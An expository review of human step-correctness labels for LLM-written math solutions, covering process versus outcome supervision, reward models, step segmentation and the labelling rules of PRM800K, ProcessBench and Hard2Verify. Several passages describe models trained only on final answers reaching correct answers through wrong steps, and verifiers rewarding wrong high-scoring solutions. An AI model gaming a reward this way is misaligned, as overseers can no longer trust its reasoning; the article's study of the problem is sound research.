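# Reliability and cost of human step-correctness labels for math solutions

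## Step labels, final-answer checks and the models trained on them

A step-correctness label is a person's judgment of one step in a written solution to a math problem. The solutions usually come from a large language model, which writes out its reasoning step by step before stating an answer. An annotator reads the steps in order and marks each one as correct, wrong or, under some schemes, neutral. Researchers use these labels to train other models to check solutions automatically, and to test how well such models do it.

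A much cheaper way to judge a solution is to ignore the reasoning and compare the final answer with a known one, which a program can do. This check misses some problems, and they account for much of the interest in step labels. Reliable step labels are still hard to get, and Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, call obtaining them "a central bottleneck".

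### One solution, labelled twice

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, reproduces the screen its annotators used. It shows a school exercise, which is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14. The model's solution sets up an equation and multiplies it out over five lines. Suppose it then wrongly gives x = 7.

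| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | correct |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | correct |
| 3 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | correct |
| 5 | 5x = 6x − 14 | correct |
| 6 | x = 7 | wrong |
| Whole solution | Final answer 7, known answer 14 | wrong |

Final-answer checking gives this solution a single mark, in the bottom row. Step labelling gives it six marks and shows that the error is in line 6. If the model had written x = 14, every line and the answer would have been correct, so the step labels would have added nothing. Under a three-way scheme, an annotator might label line 1 neutral because it names a quantity without bringing the solution closer to the answer.

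A model trained only on final-answer checks has to infer which step made a solution wrong, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment. This gets worse on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that most generated solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one more whole solution wrong adds little information.

### Two kinds of supervision, two kinds of reward model

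Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step, including the last. Stuhlmüller and Byun drew this distinction for machine learning in general in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. They had in mind tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where outcomes aren't readily available. Later that year, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind applied the distinction to school mathematics, where outcomes are easy to check and researchers can try both kinds of feedback on the same problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as rewarding each correct step and outcome supervision as rewarding a correct final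 answer.

Much of this feedback passes through a reward model, a second model that reads a solution and returns a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score solutions from final-answer labels. The method goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who called their reward model a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They first trained a generator, the model that writes the solutions, on a set of school math problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict whether each one was right or wrong. A program marked the solutions by their final answers, so no person had to read the reasoning.

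A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels instead. After each step it returns a probability. In the version of Lightman and colleagues this is the probability that the step is correct; in that of Uesato and colleagues it is the probability that all steps so far are correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual training objective. Let y be the label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and let r be the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. Training tries to make the following loss small:

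−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

Training pushes the score towards 1 when the label is 1 and towards 0 when the label is 0. The loss treats mistaken labels the same way as correct ones. Suppose the model gives a sound step a score of 0.9. The loss is about 0.11 if the annotator marked the step correct, but about 2.30 if the annotator mistakenly marked it wrong. The mistaken label therefore strongly pushes down a score that was rightly high.

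To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply each solution's step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gives 0.98 to each of the first five lines of the fraction problem and 0.10 to the error in line 6, the solution scores about 0.09. If line 6 were correct and also scored 0.98, the solution would score about 0.89. Because one low step score is enough to make the product low, a PRM that misjudges a single step can give a correct solution a low score.

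### Picking one solution out of N

The most common use of such a score is best-of-N selection. The generator writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions per problem. In their tests of a smaller verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk, as more solutions are sampled, of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

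Best-of-N also serves as a test of reward models. Researchers fix a pool of solutions to each problem, have each reward model choose one, and count how often the chosen solution is right. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem for this test. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, with pools of eight. Both papers count a solution as right if its final answer is right. The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it ignores the steps that PRMs are trained to judge. A PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution with a correct answer and broken reasoning, and no credit for rejecting it.

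Reward models are also used in reinforcement learning, where a generator attempts problems and training reinforces whatever scores highly. An error in the score can do more lasting damage here than one bad pick, because it affects how the generator reasons in future.

### Right answers through wrong steps

A false-positive solution reaches the correct final answer through at least one wrong step. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still reaches the correct total of 6 × 2 = 12.

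The solution passes final-answer checking because its answer, 12, is correct. Both multiplications are also correct, so a program that rechecked the arithmetic would find no error either. The errors are in the wording, which says that a day contains two days and that someone goes out six face masks. Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose a bad example, from a model they had trained only on final answers. Such training rewards a correct answer regardless of the steps that led to it. In another solution, about a classroom with 30 boys, the same model repeatedly states that there are 3 boys but still reaches the correct total of 123 children.

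Other flaws are harder to see. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had annotators look for skipped essential steps, faulty logic, miscalculations that may cancel out, and misunderstandings of a concept or the problem. Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, so the count of false positives depends on what each annotator considered minor. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the false positives of another model trained on final answers into six types. In one type, the "miracle step" of the title, the solution gets past a crucial point in a way that annotators could not follow from the preceding lines.

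In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems (7 of 200), 18.8% of those to high-school competition problems (94 of 500) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH (259 of 500). Uesato and colleagues call this kind of share the trace error rate. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems. The rise with difficulty seems more likely to hold, since it appeared for every model in the study.

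For an ORM, a false-positive solution is a training example with the wrong label. The program marked the face-mask solution as right, so the ORM learns to score it highly. Cobbe and colleagues mentioned this problem in 2021, and Lightman and colleagues list it among the reasons why a comparison of ORMs with PRMs is hard to interpret. Final-answer labels are cheap and consistent, but they are sometimes wrong about the reasoning. People who read the steps well should catch those errors.

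### The problems and the labelled datasets

Most of the evidence on human step labels rests on two collections of problems. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Every final answer is a whole number, so it is simple to check automatically. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is harder. It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with each final answer in a marked box so that a program can find and compare it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who scored from 40% to 90%. The highest score came from a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical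 Olympiad. Both collections have long been too easy for leading models, but researchers still use them to test reward models and smaller generators, as in Deng and colleagues (2026).

Four sets of human labels on model-written solutions come up again and again.

Uesato and colleagues published the earliest of them, on GSM8K. Their annotators marked the first major mistake, if there was one, in each of 1,560 solutions. A fixed rule then labelled the steps before the mistake as correct and the steps from the mistake onwards as wrong, which produced 9,856 step labels. The annotators recorded one decision for roughly every six labels.

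PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the study by Lightman and colleagues, is far larger. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, and each label is positive, neutral or negative. The solutions are not a random sample, because OpenAI mostly showed its annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with its PRM at the time. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct final answer.

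ProcessBench, a test set from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. Experts gave each solution one label, either the position of its first wrong step or a mark that it has no wrong steps.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, uses even harder problems. It collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and people with mathematical training labeled all 1,860 steps. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as those that call for a proof. A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so someone or something has to judge the steps in these solutions.

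Fan and colleagues describe human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale, which is a common view. An example in the appendix of Uesato and colleagues' paper is a reason to examine that reliability more closely. The appendix shows five solutions, picked at random from those that had a correct answer but a step that annotators had marked wrong. Uesato and colleagues would have passed one of the five, in which the model correctly counts 32 sea creatures. An annotator had failed it because of a blank line before the final answer.

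Five solutions are too few to estimate an error rate. How often do careful readers agree on which step is wrong, and do they agree less often on harder problems? How much more does it cost to label a solution's steps than to check its final answer? How much do wrong labels affect the reward models trained on them and the published comparisons of process and outcome supervision?

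## Dividing a solution into steps

A language model writes a solution as continuous text, so researchers have to divide it into steps before anyone can label them. They do this in several ways, and the choice of method can change the labels even when the mathematics stays the same.

### Where the boundaries come from

The simplest method is to split the text at its line breaks. Uesato and colleagues did this with their GSM8K solutions, which were about six lines long. Line breaks suited these solutions because the generator had been trained on GSM8K's own worked solutions, which put each step on a new line. In one of their reinforcement learning experiments, the generator also wrote solutions one line at a time. It proposed 96 versions of each line and the PRM picked the best, until the final answer appeared or the solution reached 15 lines.

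Such a mechanical rule also counts a blank line as a step. An annotator marked a blank line as the first wrong step in the correct solution about 32 sea creatures, so the solution counted as a trace error. Had this happened in the training data, the rule for later steps would also have labelled the correct final answer as wrong. Deleting empty lines before labelling would prevent such errors.

Lightman and colleagues instead trained the generator to write one step per line. They showed a base model a few examples, had it solve MATH training problems, and kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the generator on these solutions for a single pass, aiming to teach it the layout but no new mathematical skills. The solutions in PRM800K all come from this generator and share its layout, but the method only works for a model that the researchers can train. According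 to *PRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with PRMs, splitting at explicit markers such as the word "Step" similarly works poorly for models that have not learned to write them.

ProcessBench used solutions from twelve generators. Some inserted double line breaks so often that the steps were short and incomplete, while others wrote long paragraphs that combined several pieces of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues worried that annotators could not apply one standard to such uneven steps, so they replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert double line breaks without changing the content. The model altered the text in under 0.5% of cases, and they removed the solutions whose final answer had changed. Changes that didn't affect the final answer may remain, but the experts judged the reformatted text, so their labels still match the dataset. The reformatted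 solutions average about five steps for GSM8K, six or seven for MATH, and seven to nine for the olympiad-level problems.

More recent work combines re-segmentation with fine-tuning. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model divide finished solutions into chunks that each serve a single purpose. They then trained smaller generators on the divided text to mark their own chunks as they wrote. They discarded any division that did not reproduce the original text exactly, which avoids the altered wording found in ProcessBench. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) takes a similar approach to long solutions in which a model goes back over its own reasoning.

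### One line or two

One problem in PRM800K is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third line of the model's solution contains two equalities, 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴. Only the second is true, because 2⁵·10⁴ and 2⁹·5⁴ both equal 320,000. The annotator marked the line wrong.

| Cut | Step | What the annotator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ | a wrong step |
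| Two lines | 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ | a wrong step |
| | 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ | a valid deduction from the wrong step |

Splitting a line of a solution into two steps adds a label to the dataset. If the second step follows logically from an error in the first, its label could be "correct" or "wrong", depending on the labeling rule for deductions from a false premise.

The same record allows a nearly controlled comparison, because the annotator also rated other versions of the third line after the mistake. One version only proposed finding the prime factors of 200,000 with a factor tree, and the annotator marked it neutral. Another added the false factorisation to the same sentence, and the annotator marked it wrong. The proposal is equally sound in both versions, but in the second it is part of the same step as an error, so a single label covers both.

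### Long steps and short steps

When a step is long, one label can cover several statements. One ProcessBench problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In its third step, the model correctly restates the range of n, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the right-hand side needs a minus sign. It then applies this formula without further error to get cos(−28°). The experts located the first error in this step, but their label doesn't identify which of the three statements was wrong, so a PRM trained on it doesn't get that information.

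This is the credit-assignment problem of outcome supervision on a smaller scale. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* that if a whole solution becomes one step and takes the label of its last line, the PRM acts as an ORM.

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues instructed models to write stepwise proofs, as in an exam, and then removed degenerate outputs and responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps. This left 200 of the 240 responses from three models, which each answered 80 problems. The filtering removed 8 of the 80 responses from Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the most steps, and 32 of the 160 from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined, which is twice the rate. The filtering makes the annotators' work more uniform, but it leaves the benchmark with fewer examples of a style that strong models use.

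Short steps cause a different problem. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which a double line break separates the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation they introduce. The first fragment makes no claim for an annotator to check, and the equation lacks the words that explain its purpose.

Shorter steps also mean more judgements. When Xiong and colleagues divided solutions into their own chunks instead of splitting at double line breaks, the average solution went from 9.6 steps to 6.0 for a small generator and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a larger one. Accuracy on MATH problems hardly changed. Human annotators would have about a third fewer labels to give, but would probably save less than a third of their time because they would still have to read the same amount of text.

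The problem is worse for models that reason at length before they answer. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting the output of most open models of this kind at double line breaks gives more than 150 steps, each only about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. The first reason it gives is that "it is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". Mathematics is one of the easier cases. In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues observe that a new line in a derivation often corresponds to logical progress, which is less true of computer code. They still consider splitting at line breaks artificial and often at odds with the flow of the reasoning.

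Step size also affects reported accuracy. In a six-step solution with one wrong step, a checker that marks every step correct is right on five of the six, or 83%. If each step is split in half and only one of the new steps contains the error, the same checker is right on eleven of twelve, or 92%. Two datasets with different step sizes can therefore give different accuracies for the same ability to find errors.

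### How the number of steps affects a solution's score

Multiplying step scores can penalise a solution for having more steps. The correct six-line solution to the fraction problem, with 0.98 on every line, scored about 0.89. If each line were split in two and the PRM gave each half 0.98, the product would fall to 0.98¹², or about 0.78, although the reasoning would be the same. A different six-line solution with 0.97 on every line would then rank higher, at 0.83, despite its lower line scores. At 0.98 per step, a flawless solution of 150 steps would score about 0.05.

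Multiplication is not wrong in itself. Let pᵢ be the probability that step i is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct. Then

P(all n steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and this product is the same wherever one cuts the text. If a line has a 0.98 chance of being correct, its two halves should score about 0.99 each on average, and twelve such halves again give about 0.89. The penalty arises when the PRM's scores do not rise as the steps get smaller, for instance because it seldom gives more than 0.98 even to a trivial statement.

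Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying step scores creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps". They also tried using the lowest step score as the solution's score. When they counted neutral steps as correct, the product led to a right answer on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the figures were 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. The bias evidently had little effect on their results, but a single generator had written all their test solutions in one layout. It could matter more when candidates come from several models, some of which break lines far more often than others. Taking the minimum does not fully remove the bias, because every extra step is another chance for the PRM to give sound reasoning a low score.

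### Experiments with different cuts

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of step size on PRMs trained with human labels. They merged neighbouring steps of PRM800K in pairs, gave each pair the label of its second step, and trained PRMs on the pairs together with the original steps. They compared these PRMs with ones trained on the original steps alone, using two base models, three training losses and two test sets. Adding the pairs raised average best-of-N accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, and by less than 2 points in eleven of them. Larger merged steps helped less consistently. With windows of up to four steps, PRMs trained with one of the three losses showed no gain on one test set and did worse than those trained on the original steps on the other. The merged steps were also additional training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from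 step size.

Their merging rule can also produce labels that a careful reader would not give, because a merged step takes the label of its last original step. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an automatically labelled solution of seven steps, of which the fourth and seventh are wrong. If steps 1 to 4 are merged, the new step is labelled wrong, and the labels no longer show that the first three steps were correct. If steps 4 to 6 are merged, the new step is labelled correct because step 6 is correct, even though it contains the error in step 4. This second problem should be rare in PRM800K, where annotators usually stopped at the first wrong step, so a merged step that contains the mistake normally ends with it.

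In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divided each solution at the 2% of tokens about which the generator was least confident, on the theory that it makes decisions at these points. Only 2.7% of the cuts in their mathematical data fell on line breaks, and about a fifth fell inside mathematical expressions. They then tested four PRMs with scores taken at different positions, comparing low-confidence points with five random positions for two PRMs, and line breaks with random positions for the other two. Accuracy in picking one solution out of 64 changed by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and one PRM did better at random positions than at the low-confidence points it had been trained on.

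This suggests that the exact scoring positions matter little for choosing a whole solution. It is weaker evidence about the scores of individual steps, because best-of-N selection checks only the final answer. Liu and colleagues also labeled steps automatically, by having a model continue from each step and checking whether it could still reach the correct answer. This method can be used even when a step ends in the middle of a formula, but half a formula may contain no claim for a person to judge.

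Splitting a solution at tokens the model is uncertain about can also produce too many fragments. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which monitors a model's confidence as the model writes, found that these steps were too short and had to impose a minimum length. Its own method splits at double line breaks instead, to keep the reasoning in each paragraph together.

None of these experiments had people label the same solutions divided into steps in two different ways. Cases like the factorisation of 200,000 show that the way a solution is divided can change a human label, but they don't show how often this happens.

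## Rules for marking a step correct, neutral or wrong

An annotator can object to a step in a solution because it is false, because it is true but unjustified, or because it brings the solution no closer to the answer. Most labelling rules combine these three separate judgments into one mark.

A solution in the appendix of Uesato and colleagues' paper shows how hard it can be to choose a label for a step. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18 crates, a total of 65, so he misses his target by 55. In the first line, the model subtracts the four numbers from 120 but doesn't work out the result. The second line is "120 crates - 55 crates = 65 crates". In the third, the model concludes that Sam sold 65 crates and was off by 55.

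An annotator marked the second line wrong. The line is true, and correctly gives the number of crates sold, if 55 is the result of the subtraction in the first line, but it is false if 55 is supposed to be the number sold. Because 55 is never explained, the annotator may have been objecting to a false statement or to a missing explanation. Uesato and colleagues overruled the mark on the blank line in the same set of five solutions but let this one stand.

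### Four written rules

The four sets of human labels come with different definitions of a wrong step.

| Source | What the annotator records | When a step is wrong | Help for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | First major mistake | Its information is incorrect, or the solver must undo it to reach the solution | Reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | Positive, neutral or negative for each step, up to the first negative | It is false, hard to check, out of place or unreasonable | Final answer only |
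| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | First wrong step | It has a mathematical, logical, conceptual or completeness error, or another fault the expert recognises | Reference solution and answer |
| Pandit and colleagues (Hard2Verify) | Correct or incorrect for each step | It has a calculation error, does not follow from earlier correct steps, or misuses a known result | Official solution |

Uesato and colleagues' definition does not mention explanation or give a threshold for a "major" mistake. In another of their five examples, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each. The model's calculator note gives the price as 0.1000000000000002 and the total as 6.00000000000001, and the model then correctly writes $6. An annotator marked this line as the first major mistake, although the discrepancy is far less than a cent and the final answer is right. The annotator who marked the blank line in the sea-creature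 solution wrong, however, was not following the definition, because that line contains no information and leaves the solver nothing to undo.

Zheng and colleagues describe four kinds of error. Mathematical errors include wrong calculations and misapplied formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a mathematical idea or of the problem. Completeness errors are missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

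These categories overlap. For example, using the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ) could count as misapplying a formula or as misunderstanding the cosine's symmetry. Zheng and colleagues considered it impractical to classify every error, so they did not ask the experts to record error types. The ProcessBench labels therefore don't show how many solutions failed because of a false statement and how many because of a missing justification.

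The help annotators receive can also affect how they apply a rule. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions so that annotators would not favour one method, but gave them the final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues saw this kind of bias when they initially asked annotators to correct each mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model was following a different, valid method. Pandit and colleagues provided official solutions but told annotators that other approaches could be equally valid.

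### Great, Okay and Bad

OpenAI released the PRM800K labels with unusually detailed annotator instructions, one document for each of the project's two phases. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, annotators rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. These ratings appear in the data as +1, 0 and −1.

A Great step had to be correct, fit the steps before it, and be checkable in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if the annotator was rusty in that area of mathematics. Annotators could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they needed pencil and paper, or the theorem was too obscure to find quickly, they were supposed to mark the step Bad even if it was true.

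Finally, a Great step must be something a smart person might reasonably try. It can lead in the wrong direction, as long as this is not immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. Lightman and colleagues reproduce a solution that includes such an attempt. The task is to find an odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The model finds that (t + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2. It tries t + 1 = 3, which gives 9 and fails, and then t + 1 = 5, which gives 25 and works. The failed trial is true, easy to check and reasonable, so it meets the conditions for Great.

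Labelers mark a step "okay" if it is true and appropriate but adds nothing. Examples are a line that repeats the problem, a remark that the problem is hard, or a word of encouragement.

Bad covers a much wider range. A step is Bad if any part of it is false, but also if it is gibberish, off topic or too poorly explained to check quickly. It is also Bad if it takes an unreasonable approach, goes in circles or runs into an obvious dead end. A negative label in PRM800K can therefore mean any of these things, and the sample record that OpenAI published has no field for the reason. A PRM trained on these labels learns to give all such steps low scores, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a step is false.

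This broad definition makes sense if researchers want a generator to write solutions that people can follow, because it penalises steps that people can't easily check. The 30-second limit also saves annotators from redoing long calculations. But it makes the label depend on the annotator, since one may recognise a trigonometric identity at once while another may have to work it out on paper.

A step can also be easy to check without being justified. In another problem that Lightman and colleagues reproduce, the model needs a long series of trigonometric identities to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3. If a model solving a larger problem stated this result in a single line, an annotator could confirm with a calculator within seconds that both sides are about −1.732. The annotator might then label the line Great, even though it wouldn't show a reader why the result is true.

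The instructions allow annotators some judgement on the boundaries between Great and Okay and between Okay and Bad. If a problem involves n!, the statement n! = 1 × 2 × … × n can be Great because it is a first step towards a solution, or Okay because everyone knows it. A cheerful remark can be Okay or Bad, depending on whether the annotator finds the tone appropriate. Annotators do not have to be fully consistent about such cases. They can also choose "Unsure" for statements that the instructions do not cover, but should do so sparingly. According to the repository, the flag for steps that annotators did not know how to label was rarely used.

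The second line of the model's solution in the sample record about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 is also a borderline case. It proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common factors. The method is sound, and the reference solution in MATH also uses prime factors. The annotator gave the line a 0, but another annotator could reasonably have given it +1, because a step that sets a useful direction could count as Great.

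### A missing case and a list that goes on too long

The instructions include two worked examples where it is unclear how to label a step. One is a solution to x² + x = 0.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0 | Great | True and useful |
| If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0 | Great or Okay | True, but it leaves some confusion about x = 0 |
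| Answer: x = −1 | Bad | The solution x = 0 is missing |

The second line is true because it begins with "if x is not 0". The model's mistake is never returning to the case x = 0. No line contains that omission, so annotators following the instructions attach it to the last line. The same rule applies to proofs. The closing "QED" is Bad if the solution concludes that it is done because −1 is an integer, but the closing line is Great if it adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is an integer too.

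Pandit and colleagues adopted the same convention for when a whole proof omits a case. If the gap is in an intermediate result, their annotators mark the step that states that result as wrong. In their example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for integers. The step that concludes the positive case is marked wrong.

The definition in ProcessBench does not specify which step to mark when a solution misses a case. If a solution divides by x without considering x = 0, one expert might mark the division and another might mark the final answer. Their labels would count as a disagreement even though both experts noticed the same error.

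The other example is about progress. The problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the model lists the powers of 2 one by one. Their last digits repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. The first few lines are Great because they help reveal this pattern. Later lines are Okay because they only delay the observation that the digits repeat. According to the instructions, the change from Great to Okay could reasonably come anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

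Suppose one annotator switches to the neutral label, Okay, at 2⁶ and another at 2¹⁰. In a list of ten lines, they label the four lines from 2⁶ to 2⁹ differently, so they agree on 60% of the steps. Both have followed the instructions, and both accept that every line is true. The disagreement disappears if the researchers later count neutral steps as correct, but if they count them as wrong, the two sets of labels differ on whether four true statements are errors.

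A list that goes on for much longer can be labeled Bad, because the instructions also apply that label to repetition that should obviously stop. Annotators in the second phase stopped at the first Bad step, so the "first error" recorded for such a solution could be a true statement about a power of 2.

### Two meanings of neutral

Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label in two ways. In the main text of their paper, neutral indicates ambiguity and covers steps that are "subtly misleading" or that suggest a poor approach without stating anything false. In the appendix on labelling, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets all these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative.

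The two definitions can give the same step different labels. An accurate restatement of the problem is neither ambiguous nor misleading, so it would be positive under the main text's definition, which requires a positive step only to be correct and reasonable. It is neutral under the appendix's definition because it makes no progress. A poor suggestion that is technically valid is neutral under the main text's definition, but negative under the appendix's if the annotator considers it unreasonable. The instructions also put unreasonable suggestions under Bad.

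The data seem to follow the appendix. In the sample record, the first line restates the task of finding the greatest common factor. OpenAI explains in a comment that the line is rated 0 because it "isn't incorrect, but it does not make any progress". This is only one record, and annotators may also have used 0 for doubtful steps.

Progress may have become part of the label because of how the first phase worked. Annotators rated several possible next steps at once, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive steps. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless neutral steps that were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. In the second phase, the model wrote the whole solution before annotators labeled it, so the labels no longer affected how it continued, but the distinction between Great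 and Okay remained.

Later work has used both meanings. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) defines a neutral step as one that is correct but makes no progress. *WizardMath* (2023), which has a language model label the steps, combines the two meanings in its prompt, where a score of 0 covers steps that are ambiguous, meaningless, subtly misleading or unhelpful. The prompt also calls for a score of −1 if a step leads to a wrong final answer, so the label depends partly on the outcome of the solution. Two datasets with the same three scores may therefore record quite different judgements.

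### How much the choice mattered for picking answers

Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps until they used their PRM to score solutions. The PRM learned to predict a separate probability for each of the three labels. For example, if it gives an opening line a 28% chance of being positive, 70% neutral and 2% negative, the line scores 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.28 if neutral counts as negative.

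They tried both options with each of their two ways of combining step scores. The table gives the share of the 500 test problems for which the chosen solution had the right final answer.

| Neutral counts as | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral steps as negative reduced the number of problems solved by four out of 500 when a solution's score was the product of its step scores, and increased it by one when the score was the lowest step score. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Lightman and colleagues call them minor. They counted neutral steps as positive in the rest of their work.

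For this PRM and this generator, the treatment of neutral steps hardly affected how often the system picked a right answer. This is weak evidence about whether annotators could tell neutral steps from the others. All the candidate solutions came from one generator, which often began by restating the task. If every candidate opens with the same sort of line, counting that line as negative lowers all their products by a similar factor, and the ranking stays much the same. A change in the ranking also matters only if the new top-ranked solution has a different final answer.

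The test also varied only how neutral steps were counted after training. Lightman and colleagues didn't retrain the PRM with neutral steps merged into the positive or negative ones, so the table doesn't show what the third label contributed during training. They also couldn't test the ambiguity within the negative label this way, because annotators gave false steps and poorly explained steps the same label.

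### How much justification a proof needs

Justification matters more in proof-writing tasks because a grader can't rely on a final answer. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to check every theorem or earlier result that a step uses. All of the result's assumptions must hold, and the solution must state the result's consequence correctly and apply it properly to the problem.

Hard2Verify also gives instructions for what it calls hand-wavy arguments, such as a claim that the second case of a proof follows like the first. The annotator has to verify that the earlier argument carries over. If it does, the step can be correct even though the model left out the details. This is nearly the reverse of the rule in PRM800K, where a step that needs pencil and paper is Bad.

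In practice, the annotators sometimes objected to missing details. In a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread out. Annotators found that the proof ignored one case, which is a clear gap. They also objected that the model should have specified the estimate it was using and its choice of n. An annotator willing to fill in those details might have accepted that part of the step.

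*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) takes a stricter approach. One of its prompts has a model look for non-trivial claims introduced with "it is clear that", inductions that are mentioned but not carried out, and arguments that are said to extend to another case without proof. A step has a gap if it would need more justification in a competition submission, and a proof with essential gaps is incorrect. A step that appeals to a similar argument could therefore fail here and pass in Hard2Verify, even if the claim about the second case is true.

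The human annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise accept a claim only if the proof sufficiently justifies it. They note plausible but unsupported claims and treat them conservatively. They judge the proof as a whole and record all relevant issues up to the first fatal error. Hard2Verify's annotators had to document every error, however minor. The *AdvancedMathBench* annotators also check whether a proof respects any restriction on the method, so a true, fully justified step can still break the problem's rules.

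Taken literally, the written rules can give different labels to the same kind of step:

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K instructions | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False calculation | Wrong | Bad | Wrong |
| True result that takes pencil and paper to check | Correct | Bad | Correct if the annotator can confirm that it follows |
| Accurate restatement of the problem | Correct | Okay | Correct |
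| Reasonable attempt that the solver later has to undo | Wrong | Great | Correct if its reasoning is valid |

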